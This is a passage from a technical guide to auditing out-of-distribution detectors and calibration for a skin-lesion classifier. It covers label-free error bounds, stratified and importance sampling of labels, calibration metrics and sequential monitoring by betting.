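$$q \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

A threshold below the original one would flag more images and exceed $\alpha$ in world A, so lowering it cannot avoid the limit. In the example, the rule may flag at most 1,000 of the 1,450 images, or 69%, so it catches at most 69% of the outliers in world B. The table gives this maximum for other values.

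| Base rate | Ceiling at a 10% false alarm rate | Ceiling at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 84% |
| 5% | 69% | 51% |
| 10% | 53% | 34% |

The ceiling applies to outliers that score like unusual lesions. If the 500 outliers all scored higher than every lesion, flagging the top 10% of the stream would catch all of them in world B and still give a false alarm rate of 10% in world A. So if the detector gives pictures of dogs extreme scores, the theorem matters less for them than for rare lesion types.

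### Correcting a threshold without labels

Balachandran also gives a procedure, CDC, that gives up detection to control false alarms. It needs in-distribution reference scores and a window of $n$ recent production scores. The number $\eta$ sets the permitted chance of failure.

1. Compute the conformal p-value of each production score against the reference scores.
2. Estimate the base rate. If the reference scores are representative, half of the ordinary inputs should have p-values above 0.5, while clear outliers should have low ones. The estimate is therefore $\hat\pi = 1 - 2 \times (\text{share of p-values above } 0.5)$.
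3. Add a margin for chance to get an upper estimate, $\hat\pi_{\text{up}} = \hat\pi + 2\sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/(2n)}$.
4. Set the threshold so that a share $\alpha(1-\hat\pi_{\text{up}}) - \varepsilon_n$ of the production scores exceeds it, where $\varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/(2n)} + 1/n$.
5. Apply this threshold to the next batch, then update the window and repeat.

Suppose $\alpha = 10\%$, $\eta = 5\%$, and 46% of 4,000 p-values are above 0.5. The estimated base rate is 8%, the upper estimate is 12.3%, and CDC flags the top 6.6% of scores. As in the flag-rate calculation, the false alarm rate stays below 10% as long as the upper estimate is no lower than the true base rate, because the flag rate divided by the share of ordinary inputs is at most $\alpha$ even if every flagged input is ordinary.

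The procedure is useless on small windows. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and a window of 500 production scores, the margins exceed the permitted flag rate, so CDC flags nothing.

Balachandran evaluated CDC on 1,695 streams with base rates of at most 10% in which the old threshold gave a false alarm rate of 12% or more. With CDC, the false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. The median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set on held-out in-distribution inputs would have achieved, and 63% when the experiment was repeated with new seeds. This median was 81% at a base rate of 1%, 75% at 5% and 54% at 10%. The medians at 5% and 10% are slightly above the theoretical ceiling, which is possible because real outliers don't exactly match the highest-scoring ordinary inputs.

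The choice of streams favours the procedure. Ordinary inputs that score higher than the reference data have low p-values, which makes CDC overestimate the base rate, a conservative error. Outliers that score like typical lesions make it underestimate the base rate. If there is no drift and the outliers are indistinguishable from ordinary lesions, the estimate is close to zero, whatever the true base rate. Balachandran assumes that the first effect is at least as large as the second, and the two-world theorem implies that nobody can check this without labels. The consequences are mild when outliers are rare. With a true base rate of 10% and an estimate of zero, the false alarm rate could reach 11.1% instead of 10%.

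Frequent outliers cause a different problem. CDC flags at most about 10% of the stream when $\alpha = 10\%$, so if 30% of the inputs are out-of-distribution, it misses at least two thirds of them.

An auditor can calculate the CDC threshold from production scores and reference scores, then compare it with the provider's threshold, which they can't change. If the provider's threshold is at least as high, its false alarm rate is also at most $\alpha$, under the same assumptions. The provider can supply the reference scores, or the auditor can submit their own reference images. Fresh images avoid the excess caused by the network's fit to its training data. But they remove the bias that kept the estimate conservative, so the auditor depends more on the outliers having high scores.

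The auditor can avoid using reference scores by replacing $\hat\pi_{\text{up}}$ with an assumed maximum base rate. This version needs no assumption about the outliers' scores, but the window must still represent the inputs to which the threshold applies. Balachandran's proof also assumes that the production scores are independent, although CDC kept false alarms below 10% in all his streams with bursts.

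### Claims that unlabelled inputs can support

An audit that relies on unlabelled inputs should state its assumptions as part of each finding. The first clinic's result, for example, would read "the false alarm rate for the source of these 4,000 images is at most 4.8%, if no more than 10% of the source's images are out-of-distribution". A reader who thinks the share of out-of-distribution images could be 20% can then recalculate the limit as 5.4%.

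| Claim | Needed besides production inputs | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The false alarm rate is below, or above, a given value | flags | a maximum base rate; independent inputs |
| The miss rate is above a given value | flags | a minimum base rate; independent inputs |
| The stated probabilities are miscalibrated | stated probabilities | a limit on the base rate that their average violates |
| The inputs or scores differ from the reference set | reference images or scores | independent inputs |
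| The classifier's accuracy is about a given value | class probabilities or logits; labelled reference images | known classes only; confidence relates to correctness as before |
| The classifier's accuracy is at least a given value | logits or features; labelled reference images | the critic is at least as pessimistic as the truth; for ODD, no extra errors on familiar-looking inputs |

The table has no row for the claim that the miss rate is *below* a given value, which is the claim providers would most like to make. Outliers that score like typical lesions can't be detected from the scores or the flag rate, so a stream with hundreds of them can look the same as a stream with none. To find them, someone has to look at images the detector accepted.

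## Evidence from production inputs labelled by people

People who check accepted images for misses need a definition of "out-of-distribution" that they can apply to one image at a time.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

*OpenOOD v1.5* defines "out-of-distribution" relative to a reference distribution, which an outside auditor doesn't have. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the choice of distribution to the application. It also mentions a definition based on inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". An auditor should treat "cannot" and "does not want to" as separate criteria.

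Under a *documented-use* definition, an image is out-of-distribution if the provider never meant the system to handle it. A labeller applying this definition needs the image, the documentation and sometimes a record of which camera took the picture.

Under a *failure* definition, an image is out-of-distribution if the system gets it wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the inputs it gets right, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects everything else. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposes rejecting inputs where the prediction differs from what a person would expect, which it takes to be the correct label. To apply a failure definition, the labeller needs the correct diagnosis, which may require a biopsy.

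The choice of definition can greatly change the measured detection rate. Suppose a clinic submits 1,000 images, of which 20 fall outside the documented use, and the classifier misdiagnoses 147 of the other 980. The detector flags all 20, plus 5% of the rest regardless of whether the diagnosis is right. Its detection rate is 100% under the documented-use definition. Under the failure definition, it should have flagged 167 images (the 20 plus the 147 misdiagnosed) but caught only about 27, or 16%.

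Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, favour failure labels when a detector is meant to catch a classifier's mistakes. They point out that what counts as an outlier is highly subjective under covariate shift. For example, if a classifier tells apes from bears, it is unclear whether an ape of a breed missing from the training data is an outlier. The choice of label also affects which detector looks best. When they tested how well scores predicted errors under many kinds of shift, the maximum softmax probability did best overall, although it does poorly in many tests of unfamiliarity.

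The documented-use definition is usually better for checking a detector's stated error rates. It matches what most providers claim, and its labels stay valid when the provider updates the model, whereas failure labels change because each version makes different mistakes. Classifiers also misdiagnose some ordinary lesions, so a wrong diagnosis doesn't show that the image was unusual. If the labellers also record the correct diagnosis wherever they can, the auditor can calculate failure rates from the same images.

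### When labellers disagree

Some images are hard to label, such as a mole photographed through a smudged lens. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), which studies label errors in training data, notes that real annotation errors are more common for some classes and images than for others. An auditor therefore can't assume that labelling errors average out.

A sensible procedure is to have two dermatologists label each image independently, without seeing the flag or the score, and have a third decide when they disagree. If they disagree because the documentation is vague, the auditor should ask the provider to settle the rule, without revealing which images the detector flagged, and then have every affected image relabelled.

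Some images will remain ambiguous. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) treats each label as a random draw, which covers both careless labellers and images with no clear answer. An image that two of three labellers call out-of-distribution would then count as two thirds of an out-of-distribution image. An auditor can also calculate every result twice, counting all doubtful images first as in-distribution and then as out-of-distribution. This is cruder, but it shows how much the finding depends on those images.

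### A stratified audit of a million images

Suppose a detector has processed 1,000,000 images and flagged 20,000 of them. The auditor can have at most 2,500 of the images labelled, and divides these labels between two groups, or *strata*, the flagged images and the unflagged images.

| Stratum | Images | Labelled | Out-of-distribution among labelled | Estimated out-of-distribution in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
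| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 12,000 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 4,900 |

The estimated total is 16,900 out-of-distribution images, a base rate of 1.7%. The detector caught 12,000 of them, and its other 8,000 flags were false alarms:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{12{,}000}{16{,}900} = 71\%, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{8{,}000}{983{,}100} = 0.8\%$$

The detection rate is uncertain because it depends on only ten missed images in a sample of 2,000. If the images are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 0.24% to 0.92%. The detector may therefore have missed about 2,350 to 9,000 images, which puts the detection rate between 57% and 84%. This range excludes the uncertainty in the flagged sample, which would move the estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points either way.

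If the provider claims a false alarm rate of at most 1% and a detection rate of 80%, this audit supports the first claim, since the 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.7% to 0.9%. It can neither confirm nor reject the second claim.

Labelling errors matter most among the unflagged images. If dermatologists wrongly call just 0.25% of ordinary images out-of-distribution, about five of the ten apparent misses are mistakes, and the true detection rate is about 83%. The auditor should therefore get another opinion on each of the ten and recheck a random sample of the other 1,990, because correcting errors in only one direction would bias the result in the provider's favour.

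Labelling 2,500 images chosen at random from the whole stream would give less precise estimates, because the sample would contain only about 50 flagged images and 42 out-of-distribution ones. The table compares the standard errors, in percentage points.

| Quantity | Estimate | Stratified sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| False alarm rate | 0.8% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
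| Detection rate | 71% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Stratifying by flag makes the first two estimates three to four times more precise but hardly helps with the detection rate, because the missed images are still scattered among 980,000 others. Marchant and Rubinstein give the variance of the detection rate $d$ estimated from $n$ random labels as

$$\frac{d(1-d)}{n\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. To estimate a detection rate of 71% to within 5 percentage points, an auditor would need about 19,000 random labels at a base rate of 1.7% and more than 300,000 at 0.1%.

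### Looking where misses are likely

An auditor who has the detector's scores can search the unflagged images more efficiently. Suppose they get labels for 1,000 of the 80,000 highest-scoring unflagged images and find 50 that are out-of-distribution, then get labels for 1,000 of the remaining 900,000 and find one. The estimated number of misses is still $4{,}000 + 900 = 4{,}900$, but the standard error of the detection rate falls from 6.5 to about 4.5 percentage points. Without the scores, that improvement would take about twice as many labels.

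*Importance sampling* extends this idea by giving every image its own probability of selection. If there are $N$ images and each draw selects image $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the estimated share of misses is

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k\,\frac{1/N}{q(x_k)}$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the $k$-th labelled image is a miss and 0 otherwise. The fraction corrects for the uneven selection. In the example, each draw is 6.1 times as likely to select a given high-scoring image as a purely random draw would be, so a miss in that group counts as 0.163. A miss in the low-scoring group counts as 1.84. The estimate is therefore $(50 \times 0.163 + 1 \times 1.84)/2{,}000 = 0.5\%$, as before.

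A single low-scoring miss makes up 18% of this estimate, and with more extreme sampling probabilities one image could dominate it. To prevent this, the auditor can draw half of the sample uniformly at random, which keeps every weight at or below 2. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing in uniform draws for a different reason, to make the labels more useful for estimating other quantities.

Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate even when the scores are poor, but it saves labels only if the scores help locate the misses. If a rare lesion type scores like an ordinary lesion, the scores don't help the auditor find it among the low-scoring images. The auditor can instead choose images using a second detector's scores, as long as every image has some chance of being selected.

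### Measured savings in labels

*Stratified importance sampling* uses strata and uneven selection together. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, apply it as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into strata, for example by predicted class.
2. Give each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share $w_j$ of the inputs.
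3. Within each stratum, select inputs with probabilities $q_j(x)$ that rise with a score such as the classifier's uncertainty.
4. Label the selected inputs and compute

$$\hat\epsilon = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z(x_{jk})\,\frac{p_j(x_{jk})}{q_j(x_{jk})}$$

where $p_j$ gives every input in stratum $j$ the same probability.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro used this to estimate classifiers' error rates. The same formula estimates a detector's misses if $z$ marks out-of-distribution inputs that the detector didn't flag. The table gives relative efficiency, the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of each method. A value of 6 means random sampling needs about six times as many labels for the same precision.

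| Data | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own data | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company's own data | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer records | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.8% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
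| Credit defaults | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest savings came where errors were rarest, which is encouraging for an auditor looking for rare misses. Combining the methods also protected against a bad choice of score. On the breast cancer records, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random sampling. But the combination isn't always best. Strata fix how many labels each group gets, but allocating labels by group size can take them away from the groups with the most errors. On a smaller collection of digits with 80 labels, importance sampling alone reached 3.44 and the combination only 2.20.

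These results come from selected combinations of strata and selection rules. An auditor has to choose a combination before seeing any labels, and so may save less.

Other methods adjust the selection as labels come in. Marchant and Rubinstein label in batches and use each batch to update their estimate of where the informative inputs are. They tested this by estimating the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the detection rate, on seven datasets. With 2,000 labels, their method had or tied for the lowest error on six of them. In one task, matching product records from two shops, about one pair in 1,000 was a true match, and random and ordinary stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that used uneven selection.

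*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) studied image categories that make up at most 0.1% of a collection. Its method turns scores into probabilities using the labels collected so far, uses those probabilities to choose the next batch to label, and repeats. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. With 100 labels, it could reduce the standard deviation of the F1 score to about 0.07, compared with about 0.055 for 50,000 random images.

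Poms and colleagues get part of that saving by sampling only from the highest-scoring images, at least in the early batches, and they tolerate a small bias from overlooking low-scoring ones. This is risky in an audit because the auditor could miss the out-of-distribution images that the detector is most confident about accepting.

In the same study, images chosen to evaluate one model also worked for two others trained for the same task, with at most twice the mean squared error. When a provider updates its model, an auditor may therefore be able to submit the same images again and reuse most of the labels.

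### Testing stated probabilities

If the detector reports a probability that each image is out-of-distribution, the auditor can use the same labels to test whether those probabilities are calibrated. The usual tool is a *reliability diagram*. The auditor sorts images into bins by reported probability, then plots the fraction labelled out-of-distribution in each bin against the bin's average reported probability. For a calibrated detector, the points lie close to the diagonal.

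Suppose the three groups in the example have the following average stated probabilities. A real diagram would use more bins.

| Group | Share of stream | Stated probability | Observed frequency | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2% | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Unflagged, higher scores | 8% | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| Unflagged, lower scores | 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 |

To get the stream's expected calibration error (ECE), the auditor must weight each gap by the group's share of the stream, which gives 2.0 percentage points. Weighting by the number of labelled images would give 8.4 points, because the audit deliberately oversampled high-scoring images.

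Even with an ECE of 2 points, a clinic that relies on the flags could find that only 60% of the images given an 80% probability of being out-of-distribution actually are. When out-of-distribution images are rare, ordinary images with probabilities near zero get most of the weight in the ECE. The auditor should therefore separately report the gap between predicted and observed rates for flagged images.

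Labels also improve the earlier check on the average stated probability, because the auditor can estimate the base rate instead of assuming a limit on it. The stated probabilities average 3.7% over the whole stream, but the estimated base rate is 1.7%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the difference between these averages is a lower bound on the calibration error. The auditor can therefore reject the claim that the probabilities are calibrated.

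The same methods test confidence calibration if the labellers record whether each diagnosis is correct.

### Bias in small samples, and proper scores

Measured ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Even for a perfectly calibrated detector, the observed frequency in a bin differs from the stated probability by chance, and ECE counts differences in either direction as error. In a bin with a true probability of 50%, the average gap is about 8 percentage points with 25 images and about 0.8 with 2,500.

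An auditor can use simulation to check whether chance explains the measured expected calibration error (ECE). They keep the detector's stated probabilities, generate random labels as if those probabilities were correct, and compute the ECE, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the measured ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, chance is an unlikely explanation.

*Proper scores* avoid bins altogether. The most common ones are the Brier score and the log loss. For a stated probability $p$ and a label $y$, which is 1 for an out-of-distribution image and 0 otherwise, they are

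$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The Brier score is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. For an image with a 60% chance of being out-of-distribution, the expected score is 0.24 for a stated probability of 60% and 0.28 for 80%. With the sampling weights, the average score over labelled images is an unbiased estimate of the average over the stream.

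The log loss is infinite if a detector gives a probability of zero to an image that is out-of-distribution. Afrin and Shihab prevent this by raising any probability below one in a million to that value. An auditor should state which limit they use, because a provider that rounds to three decimal places will report many zeros.

Proper scores also depend on how well a detector tells the two kinds of image apart, so they don't measure calibration alone. If every image in the example gets its group's average stated probability, the Brier score is 0.0112. A detector that gives every image the base rate of 1.7% is perfectly calibrated, but its score is worse, at 0.0166, because it doesn't tell the images apart at all.

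The auditor can isolate miscalibration by replacing the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies and measuring how much the score improves. Here it improves from 0.0112 to 0.0095. The auditor should take the frequencies from one half of the labels and compute both scores on the other half, because otherwise chance variation would look like an improvement.

### Which measures a finite sample can test

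How well this works depends on how freely the auditor may adjust the probabilities. If a detector reports many decimal places, every image may have a different stated probability. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the stated probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds and are all exactly right. However many images the auditor labels, each value appears only once, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1 and differs from the stated probability by at least 33 percentage points.

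Bins solve this problem, but errors within a bin can cancel out. Bairaktari and colleagues explain that with $m$ bins and $n$ labels, binning adds an error of order $1/m$ and sampling adds one of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The total error is smallest with about $n^{1/3}$ bins, or roughly 14 for 2,500 labels. It shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many labels.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, want a calibration measure to be *testable*, meaning that a finite sample can estimate it reliably, and *actionable*, meaning that a low value guarantees that people can make good decisions with the probabilities. The ECE without bins is actionable but not testable when the probabilities vary continuously. If a provider rounds them to whole percentages, only 101 values remain, so the ECE becomes testable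 with enough labels.

*Distance from calibration*, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones, has the opposite problem. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, three quarters of a clinic's images are out-of-distribution, and a detector gives each of these a probability of 74.9% and every ordinary image 75.1%. Changing each probability by 0.1 points, to 75%, would make the detector perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is tiny. But a clinic that reviews images with a probability of at least 75% would review all the ordinary images and none of the out-of-distribution ones.

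Rossellini and colleagues propose the *cutoff calibration error*, which looks for the worst total error over any range $I$ of stated probabilities:

$$\Delta = \sup_{I}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p\in I\}\bigr]\Bigr|$$

Here $Y$ is the label, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{p \in I\}$ restricts the average to images whose stated probability lies in $I$. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. If a clinic reviews every image whose stated probability is at least $t$, with a loss of $t$ for each unnecessary review and $1-t$ for each missed image, no other cutoff would reduce its average loss by more than $2\Delta$.

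This guarantee is too weak to be useful when out-of-distribution images are rare. In the skin-lesion example, all the gaps have the same sign, so $\Delta$ is 2.0 points and the guarantee only limits the avoidable loss to at most 4 points. But a clinic that reviewed no images would lose at most 1.7 points, because only 1.7% of its images are out-of-distribution. The auditor would need a much smaller $\Delta$ or a separate result for the flagged images.

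Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, worked out more generally which adjustments an auditor can test. They measure miscalibration by how much the best adjustment from a given set would improve a proper score. The number of labels needed depends on how complicated a pattern of values above and below a cutoff the adjustments can produce (formally, a VC dimension). Adjustments that preserve the order of the probabilities are testable, as are those that cross any cutoff only a limited number of times. Allowing every smooth adjustment makes the measure untestable, because a smooth curve can cross a cutoff any number of times through tiny wiggles.

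Bairaktari and colleagues instead change how people use the probabilities. Their measure, the *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, is testable and actionable for people who follow a specified rule, roughly that of rounding the probability before acting on it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) introduces another measure, rankECE, and proves that it is also testable and actionable.

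| Measure | Testable with finitely many labels? | What a low value guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| ECE without bins | no, if the probabilities vary continuously | no adjustment of the probabilities would improve decisions much |
| Distance from calibration | yes | nothing about decisions |
| Cutoff calibration error | yes | no other cutoff would improve decisions much |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | yes | good decisions for people who follow its rounding rule |

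### Hidden regions of miscalibration

All these measures group images by stated probability, so they can miss errors that depend on the kind of image. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 dermatoscope images and 1,000 phone pictures each a 20% probability of being out-of-distribution. If 5% of the dermatoscope images and 35% of the phone pictures are out-of-distribution, the overall frequency is 20%. The reliability diagram then shows no error, even though the stated probability is too high for the dermatoscope images and too low for the phone pictures.

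If the clinic records which camera took each picture, the auditor can draw two diagrams. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method for cases in which nobody knows the relevant groups in advance. It starts from the residual $r_i = y_i - p_i$, the label minus the stated probability. A single residual is mostly noise, but the average over similar inputs shows whether the probabilities for that kind of input are too high or too low:

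$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

The weight $K$ is larger for more similar inputs. A small neural network learns a measure of similarity through a representation trained to make the local averages as far from zero as possible. Without a constraint, the network could isolate every input and make pure noise look like miscalibration, so the training penalises neighbourhoods with too few inputs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then measure the miscalibration of the regions they find on separate test data.

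In a simulation with 10,000 points in three clusters, the probabilities were too high in one cluster and too low in another, but the overall diagram looked almost perfect. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors, without using the cluster labels.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also applied the method to 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 6 percentage points higher than the overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test examples on average. Correcting the probabilities region by region reduced the errors there, whereas standard corrections based only on the stated probability often worsened calibration in regions where it had been good.

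They did not test the method on out-of-distribution detectors, and auditing one would probably be harder. The simulation used 8,000 labelled points for training, while the example audit has 2,500 labels in total and only 351 out-of-distribution images among them. With so few labels, an auditor could perhaps find a large region, such as all phone pictures, but not a small one. The auditor would also have to hold back some labels to confirm any finding.

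### How many labels a new setting needs

A provider may offer labelled data from another hospital to reduce the number of new labels needed. This helps only if the two settings are related in a known way. Afrin and Shihab prove that without a known relation, two versions of the new setting can look identical until someone labels its inputs, and any procedure has a calibration error of at least 25 percentage points in one of them. For example, if the true frequency is 25% in one version and 75% in the other, any single stated probability is at least 25 points away from one of the two.

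Afrin and Shihab also measured how much new labels help when language models judge whether answers are correct and state a probability. They transferred corrections for these probabilities between eight kinds of task. A correction fitted on another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a temperature correction fitted on only 16 labels from the new task.

A provider can improve its probabilities with a handful of local labels, but an auditor needs far more to show that a transferred correction has failed. The formal test compares average accuracy and average stated probability across the two tasks, with a safety margin for random variation. Even with 1,024 labels, it had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure.

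Even more labels are needed if a claim must hold for every class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return several plausible labels, with a separate threshold for each class. The goal is for the returned set to include the correct label at least 90% of the time in every class. Averages can hide large failures in individual classes. In one test on images of household objects, a classifier with a single threshold from its original setting included the correct label 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for the worst class.

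Han and colleagues prove that, under unrestricted shift, unlabelled inputs can't determine these thresholds. To estimate all $K$ of them to within $\varepsilon$, an auditor needs a number of labels per class proportional to

$$\frac{\ln K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many labels, while the number of classes has little effect on the number per class.

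There is also a minimum below which the method can't set any useful threshold. If at most a share $\alpha$ of each class may fall above its threshold, and all $K$ thresholds must be valid together with probability at least $1-\delta$, each class needs at least

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

labels. With 60 classes, $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the minimum is 74. Results just above it are very cautious. In an experiment on recognising human actions, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from an ordinary method without the joint guarantee when each class had 79 labels, and still 2.3 times as large with 149.

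The same calculation applies to out-of-distribution detectors. An auditor who wants to find a detector threshold for each of eight lesion types that flags at most 10% of those lesions needs at least 55 confirmed examples of each type. If one type makes up 1% of the clinic's images, the auditor would need a random sample of about 5,500 images to get 55 examples of it. The auditor may find them sooner in the clinic's biopsy records, but doctors tend to biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so the detector may flag these more often than other lesions of the same type.

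## Evidence gathered over time from a live system

An audit of one batch of labelled images describes the detector as it was when it processed them. The provider may since have updated the model, or the clinic may have bought new cameras. Self-updating detectors can also change abruptly on their own. Balachandran proves that in some of these detectors, the share of ordinary inputs in the outlier memory jumps when the base rate crosses a critical value, and may not return to its earlier level when the base rate does. To keep a finding current, an auditor has to keep testing, but repeated testing causes a statistical problem.

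### Why a weekly test eventually fails a good detector

Here, an *alert* is a monitor's warning that a claim has failed, as distinct from the detector's own false alarms. A *false alert* is one raised while the claim is still true.

Suppose a detector's false alarm rate is exactly the stated 5%. Every week the auditor tests this claim on new images, using a test that wrongly rejects a true claim 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alert in $n$ weeks is

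$$1 - 0.95^n$$

If a well-calibrated detector is tested on a new batch of images each week at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after 14 weeks, 93% after a year and 99.5% after two years. Pooling all the images collected so far slows this increase but doesn't prevent false alarms, because chance variation will almost surely push the pooled result past the 5% limit eventually.

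The auditor could divide the 5% among a year's 52 tests, giving each an error rate of about 0.1% (a Bonferroni correction). This works for one year, but the auditor must fix the number of tests in advance, and such strict tests often miss small violations.

### Five drift detectors over 30 quiet days

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alerts from five common drift detectors, which compare each day's batch of inputs with reference data. Singh used census records with 14 features and drew all 30 daily batches from the reference data, so there was no drift to detect. In a separate test, Singh gradually shifted people's ages. The table gives averages over five runs.

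| Detector | False-alert days out of 30, 50 inputs a day | 100 inputs | 200 inputs | 500 inputs | Share of drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Classifier separating new from reference data | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
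| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% |

The population stability index, popular in banking, is the sum of $(q-p)\ln(q/p)$ over a feature's bins, where $p$ and $q$ are a bin's shares of the reference data and the new data. With ten bins and no drift, it averages roughly $9/n$ for a batch of $n$ inputs. For 50 inputs that is 0.18 per feature, close to the usual alert threshold of 0.2.

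The other results look better than an auditor should expect. A test with a true 5% error rate would average 1.5 false alerts in 30 days, but the last three detectors averaged at most 0.6, so their error rates were evidently well below the nominal rate. Even 0.2 false alerts in 30 days is more than two a year. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alerts, but his tables show the same counts with and without it.

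### A test that can run indefinitely

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses *testing by betting*, a method that limits the chance of a false alert over the whole life of the monitor. An outside auditor can run it because it needs only the system's outputs and the labels that arrive later.

The null hypothesis is that at every step, given everything that happened before, the expected error is at most a permitted rate $\epsilon$. To test a stated false alarm rate, the auditor takes the production images that people have labelled in-distribution, in order. The error $z_t$ is 1 if the detector flagged image $t$ and 0 if it didn't. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that errors will exceed the permitted rate:

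$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + b_i\,(z_i - \epsilon)\bigr)$$

The auditor must choose each bet $b_i$ before using $z_i$, and the bet must lie between 0 and $1/\epsilon$ so that wealth can't become negative. The monitor raises an alert when the wealth $W_t$ reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for $\delta = 0.05$.

If the provider's claim is true, each factor averages at most 1, so no betting strategy can make the average wealth exceed 1. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were greater than one in 20, an auditor who stopped on reaching 20 would have an average wealth above 1, which is impossible. The chance of ever raising a false alert is therefore at most $\delta$, even if the auditor checks after every image.

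The guarantee allows dependent images but requires the expected error, given the past, to stay within the limit. Five pictures of one patient can violate this requirement because the detector tends to treat them alike. The auditor can instead use one $z$ per patient, equal to the share of that patient's pictures that were flagged, since the test accepts any value between 0 and 1.

### How many labels an alert takes

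Suppose the permitted rate is 5%, the true false alarm rate is 10%, and $\delta = 0.05$. The constant bet that makes wealth grow fastest is

$$b = \frac{0.10 - 0.05}{0.05 \times 0.95} = 1.05$$

Each flagged image then doubles the wealth, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.947. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.10 \ln 2 + 0.90 \ln 0.947 = 0.0207$$

per image. Reaching 20 takes growth of $\ln 20 = 3.00$, so the alert comes after roughly $3.00/0.0207 = 145$ labelled in-distribution images. Individual runs vary a lot, and the alert could easily come after 50 images or after 300.

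The same calculation for other true rates shows how slowly evidence of a small violation builds up.

| True false alarm rate | Best constant bet | Labelled in-distribution images before an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.21 | about 3,000 |
| 8% | 0.63 | about 370 |
| 10% | 1.05 | about 145 |
| 20% | 3.16 | about 21 |

In practice the auditor doesn't know the true rate, and a bad bet can ruin the test. If the true rate is 6% and the auditor bets 1.05, wealth tends to shrink by about 0.9% per image, so an alert may never come. Timans and colleagues instead update the bet from the average $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of past errors:

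$$b = \frac{\hat\mu - \epsilon}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - \epsilon)^2}$$

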